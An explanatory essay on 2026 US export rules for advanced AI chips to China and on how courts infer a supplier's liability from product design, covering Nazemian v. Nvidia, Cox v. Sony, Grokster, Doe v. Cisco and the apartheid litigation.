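On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Officials had normally refused applications for China and Macau. They now consider them case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

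| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | About 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 140,000 | 22,000 | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, so officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. The memory limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed.

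The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment. The buyer can't be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Exports to China can't delay American orders, and the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

That last condition discourages companies from designing another chip just for China, because a chip with no American customers would have a quota of zero. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States, and the applicant must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. A supplier could still design a new chip that falls below the limits of 3A090, as Nvidia did with the H20, but the government could then require a license for that chip too.

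The department justified this rule, like the earlier ones, on national security grounds. In 2023 it thought that keeping such chips out of China protected the United States. In 2026, with no new information about what the H200 was designed for, it thought that selling China some of these chips under conditions would help preserve American leadership in AI.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and depends on who uses the chips. Since 2009 the department had held that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore use one in a data center in another country. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power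 to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. About 760 H100s, four or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or just over one Vera Rubin rack would reach it. That is far less than frontier training requires. At full speed on 8-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4. But they could run finished models for many users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule.

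The new license requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because the department doesn't think they pose the same threat. The exception depends on what the customer does, even if the supplier designed the chips for something else. If a data center serves permitted customers and later rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner may need a license even though the hardware hasn't changed.

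## How courts have treated design evidence against technology suppliers

Nvidia has had to defend its general-purpose argument in court at least once, in a copyright suit over software rather than chips. In *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, three authors accuse the company of training its language models on pirated books and helping customers do the same. They sued in March 2024 and added the claim about customers later, according to their lawyers, Susman Godfrey.

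The general-purpose defense can't help Nvidia with the first accusation, because there Nvidia was the user. It could help with the second, in which customers did the copying and Nvidia supplied the tools.

### Nvidia's download scripts

The tools are scripts, short programs that automate a task. Nvidia allegedly included them in its NeMo Megatron Framework, a software kit for building language models, so that customers could download a dataset called The Pile and prepare it for training. The Pile contains more than 800 gigabytes of text, including about 197,000 books that the authors say came from a pirate site.

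While Nvidia was asking the judge to dismiss the claim, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a case about an internet provider whose subscribers had shared music illegally. The Court held that a supplier is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the supplier actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

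In a brief filed on April 3, 2026, Nvidia (2026) called its framework "a general-purpose AI development platform". The company wrote that customers use it for speech recognition and for analyzing biological molecules, and can use it to train language models on licensed text. Nvidia added that the download option was off by default and that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any customer who had used it to get The Pile. It warned that cloud services and ordinary programming tools would also be at risk if misuse by customers were enough to make a supplier liable.

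Nvidia makes much the same argument about its chips in its human rights policy. But the company also wrote that the test is "whether the service is designed for infringement", not whether customers can use it to infringe. A supplier that defends itself by citing its platform's many purposes can hardly object when its opponents examine the purpose of one part.

*Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief re Cox v. Sony* (2026) argues that the case would have been different if Cox had supplied, along with its internet service, software that automatically downloaded pirated movies.

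Judge Jon Tigar largely agreed with them on May 5. He looked at the scripts rather than the whole framework and let the claim about customers proceed. He wrote that the scripts "are alleged to have no other purpose than to speed up the process ...", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*.

The scripts also helped the authors on other points, according to *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Nvidia had argued that it couldn't have encouraged infringement without advertising it. Tigar replied that advertising is only one way to encourage people and writing and distributing code for downloading copyrighted files could be another. He also thought the authors had adequately alleged that Nvidia knew about the infringement, because it had trained its own models on The Pile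 before giving customers the means to get it.

Tigar dismissed another claim, that Nvidia was liable because it controlled and profited from its customers' infringement, though he allowed the authors to revise it. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from using pirated books or that access to The Pile had attracted any customers.

The ruling does not establish that Nvidia designed the scripts for piracy. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support the claim. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), another law firm, stresses that the ruling covers only what the authors alleged, not what they proved. Nvidia denies that it designed the tools for infringement.

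Nvidia may also have a factual defense, because it told Tigar that it had trained one of its models on parts of The Pile that don't include the books. If customers could do the same, the scripts would have a lawful use. But a customer who downloads the whole dataset to get those parts still copies the books.

The court won't settle this soon. *Scheduling Order* (Tigar, 2026) gives the two sides until February 12, 2027, to gather facts. Tigar will decide after a hearing in August 2027 whether the authors can sue on behalf of others. He left the trial date for later.

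### A special part in a general whole

If Tigar had judged the framework as a whole, Nvidia would probably have defeated the argument that it had tailored its product to infringement. Because he looked at the scripts separately, the framework's other uses were irrelevant. This seems right, since lawful uses of the rest of a product don't excuse a part designed for infringement.

Patent law, which Justice Clarence Thomas cited in *Cox* as a parallel, already worked this way. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a company can't escape liability for a component that has only infringing uses by building it into a larger product with other features. The English court reasoned similarly when it refused to excuse a flick knife for also being a cigarette lighter.

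Critics of chip suppliers might try the same approach on a programmable chip. Nvidia's H100 can run physics simulations and trained models, but its E5M2 number format is useful mainly for training. If a court considered that format separately from the rest of the chip, the chip's ability to run simulations would no longer help Nvidia.

One difficulty is that a download script is easier to separate from its surroundings than E5M2 is. Nvidia could delete the scripts and leave the rest of the framework as it was, while E5M2 runs on the same tensor cores as the formats used for inference. But this difficulty isn't decisive, because Nvidia chose to support E5M2 and could have left it out.

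A part with only one function can still have both lawful and wrongful uses. The record button on Sony's Betamax, an early home video recorder, did nothing except copy television broadcasts. Film studios sued Sony over the recorder and lost in 1984, because many people used it to tape a program and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. Similarly, the E5M2 number format is designed for training, but people train spam filters as well as frontier models.

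| Part | Product | What the part does | Harmless uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download scripts | NeMo Megatron Framework | Get The Pile and prepare it for training | None, according to the authors |
| Record button | Sony's Betamax | Copies broadcasts | Watching a program later |
| E5M2 numbers | Nvidia's H100 | Store gradients during training | Training small models |
| Virgo network | Google's TPU 8t cluster | Links a very large number of chips | The largest simulations, and many smaller jobs at once |

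Examining ever smaller parts could also produce silly results. The point of a kitchen knife is good for little except piercing things, but that doesn't mean the knife is for stabbing. A sensible rule would be to examine the smallest part that the supplier could have left out while still selling a useful product. That rule would cover the scripts but probably not the point of the knife, which a cook needs.

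Nvidia's software framework was general and allegedly contained a specialized part, whereas training hardware usually consists of fairly general chips in a specialized cluster. A court that followed Tigar's approach and looked at smaller and smaller parts of such a cluster would therefore find less evidence of purpose. Critics would need to persuade the court to consider the cluster as a whole, and *Nazemian* offers no support for that approach.

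### What Cox knew

*Cox* is also relevant to the view that a supplier is responsible for what it knowingly helps people do. Cox had about six million subscribers. Over two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices about internet addresses used for piracy. Cox issued warnings and suspended accounts, but it closed only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

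Thomas, writing for seven justices, reversed the judgment. He reasoned that a company doesn't intend infringement merely because it knows some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought this rule went too far. She imagined a man who asks a company for an internet connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under Thomas's rule, the company can sell him one without any risk of liability under American copyright law, even though it is in much the same position as the shopkeeper who knowingly sold a knife to a would-be attacker.

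Sotomayor would have applied the older law of aiding and abetting, which sometimes treats people as intending a result they knew was practically certain. For example, if someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court can find that he intended to help with the shooting, even if he didn't want it to happen. She thought the record companies couldn't show that Cox had that kind of intent, just as Mexico couldn't show that the gun manufacturers had it.

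Under Thomas's rule, knowing about infringement isn't enough to make a supplier liable, so a copyright owner without evidence of encouragement has to rely on the product's design. That argument fails if the product has substantial lawful uses. Sony won on this ground even though a lower court had found that infringement was the Betamax's most conspicuous or major use. If frontier training were illegal and a similar rule applied, a supplier whose clusters spent 90% of their time on illegal training and 10% on climate models could argue that the climate work was a substantial lawful use, and it might well win.

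A product's many uses don't protect a supplier that promotes an unlawful one, however. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that people could use lawfully. The Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the companies liable because they had marketed the software as a tool for infringement. They had also advertised to users of earlier pirate services and earned more as use of the software grew.

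Thomas's rule may not extend far beyond copyright. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the Supreme Court was reluctant to add to the few exceptions it had recognized. In a negligence suit over an AI system, by contrast, the supplier's knowledge would matter a great deal.

Even in copyright cases, a company's knowledge of infringement may still matter. On March 31, 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer's suit against Twitter proceed. The photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about particular photographs and that it had ignored them all. The judge distinguished Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage piracy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz concludes that a company with an active compliance program is in a better position than one that did nothing.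 The judge's distinction seems hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and inaction aren't enough, and a higher court may not accept it.

In an earlier case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued several social media companies whose algorithms had recommended ISIS content. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. By that reasoning, a supplier that adapts its product for a wrongdoer would be easier to hold liable than one that sells the wrongdoer its standard model.

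### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. Cisco* said that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, had adapted its technology in this way. They belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or have relatives who did. Justice Sotomayor sets out their allegations in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

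According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national internet surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find and track Falun Gong members. Chinese engineers didn't know how to build one, so the party invited American companies to submit designs and chose Cisco in 2001. Cisco's engineers in California allegedly analyzed patterns in Falun Gong members' internet activity so that the system could identify individual members. Cisco later added video surveillance with facial recognition. The plaintiffs said the police used information from the system to arrest members and referred to it while torturing them.

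The plaintiffs also cited Cisco's marketing. The company allegedly handed out brochures at Chinese trade shows that presented its technology as useful for *douzheng*, the party's term for its violent campaign against Falun Gong. Internal files allegedly described Falun Gong members as "viruses" and contained promises to support the campaign.

No court tested these claims at trial, but if they are true, the software for recognizing Falun Gong members easily meets the conditions for inferring purpose from design. Someone had to study the movement's internet habits to build it, it would not help catch thieves, and Cisco could have sold China the network without it. The brochures would also confirm its purpose.

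The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, describes the same business as lawful sales of networking hardware and software to Chinese police agencies, permitted by Commerce Department rules. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a surveillance system can include ordinary routers as well as software written to find members of one religious group. Permission to export the routers wouldn't settle whether Cisco had helped with torture by writing the software.

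A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived most of it in 2023. According to Oyez's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, the appeals court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco knowingly took part in the abuses. The court required knowledge rather than a desire for anyone to be tortured, so a supplier motivated only by money could be liable.

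Under that standard, the plaintiffs didn't have to prove Cisco's purpose, but the customization helped to show what Cisco knew and how much it had contributed. An engineer can't design software to identify Falun Gong members without knowing that the customer is looking for them. And China could have bought ordinary routers from many companies, but it allegedly couldn't have built the Golden Shield without foreign help.

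On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. The main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over wrongs that violate international law. The statute doesn't itself give anyone a right to sue, but in 2004 the Court said judges could recognize such a right in rare cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that judges can no longer do so, reasoning that only Congress should create new kinds of lawsuit, particularly ones that could damage foreign relations. Without a right to sue over the abuses themselves, the plaintiffs also had no claim under the statute against Cisco for aiding them.

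One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law that covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett held that this law doesn't cover people who merely aid a torturer. Only Sotomayor disagreed with the result on that point.

The ruling therefore decided only whether such suits can exist and left open what customization proves. Barrett didn't say that the Golden Shield was a general-purpose network or that Cisco's brochures were irrelevant. Her reasoning would also have protected a company that built torture instruments to order from suits under these two laws. Chip suppliers can't cite the decision as a finding that customized technology is innocent, nor can their critics rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling, since the Supreme Court reversed it.

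In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) complains that the court could have sent the case back for a judge to examine the evidence. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. He notes that victims can still try state and foreign courts, which might hear evidence like theirs. An American harmed by an AI model would normally sue under state law anyway, and the Cisco ruling doesn't prevent that.

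### Trucks and computers in South Africa

An earlier case under the 1789 law dealt more directly with the difference between ordinary and customized products. Victims of apartheid, South Africa's former system of racial rule, sued companies that had done business with its government, including Ford, Daimler, General Motors, IBM and several banks. In April 2009, Judge Shira Scheindlin in New York had to decide which of them might have aided the government's crimes.

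In the South African apartheid litigation, Judge Shira Scheindlin distinguished between goods closely connected to a crime and goods that any government might buy. Selling the security forces ordinary cars and trucks wasn't enough for liability, even if the police drove them to a massacre, but selling armored vehicles and others adapted for military use could be, because the forces allegedly used them to attack protesters. She dismissed the claims against the banks because a loan isn't made for any particular crime. She let a claim against IBM proceed over computer systems that had allegedly helped the government strip Black South Africans of their citizenship.

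The special features had to connect the product to the abuse; customization alone wasn't enough. For example, a carmaker might fit a police truck with better air conditioning for the South African summer, but that wouldn't connect the truck to the abuse. Similarly, adapting a cooling system to a lab's building shows much less about a product's purpose than designing a network around the needs of trillion-parameter training.

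Scheindlin, like the Ninth Circuit in the Cisco case, required only that a company know it was helping with a crime. Six months later, in October 2009, the appeals court above her replaced that standard when it decided in another case, *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy*, that a company must have the purpose of helping. General Motors settled in 2012. In 2013 the Supreme Court sharply limited suits over events abroad, and Scheindlin dismissed the claims against Ford and IBM the following year.

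In 2015 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. The plaintiffs said IBM had designed a system in the United States to produce identity documents for Bophuthatswana, one of the territories that South Africa declared independent so that it could treat their inhabitants as foreigners. The judges accepted that this was relevant conduct on American soil but didn't think it supported an inference that IBM's purpose was to take away anyone's citizenship. IBM had obviously meant the system to produce identity documents, but the design couldn't show that the company also wanted what the government would do with them, as the plaintiffs needed to prove.

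The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, so no jury considered the trucks or the computers. Because of the Cisco decision, the plaintiffs couldn't bring the same suit under the 1789 law today, however much a company had customized its products.
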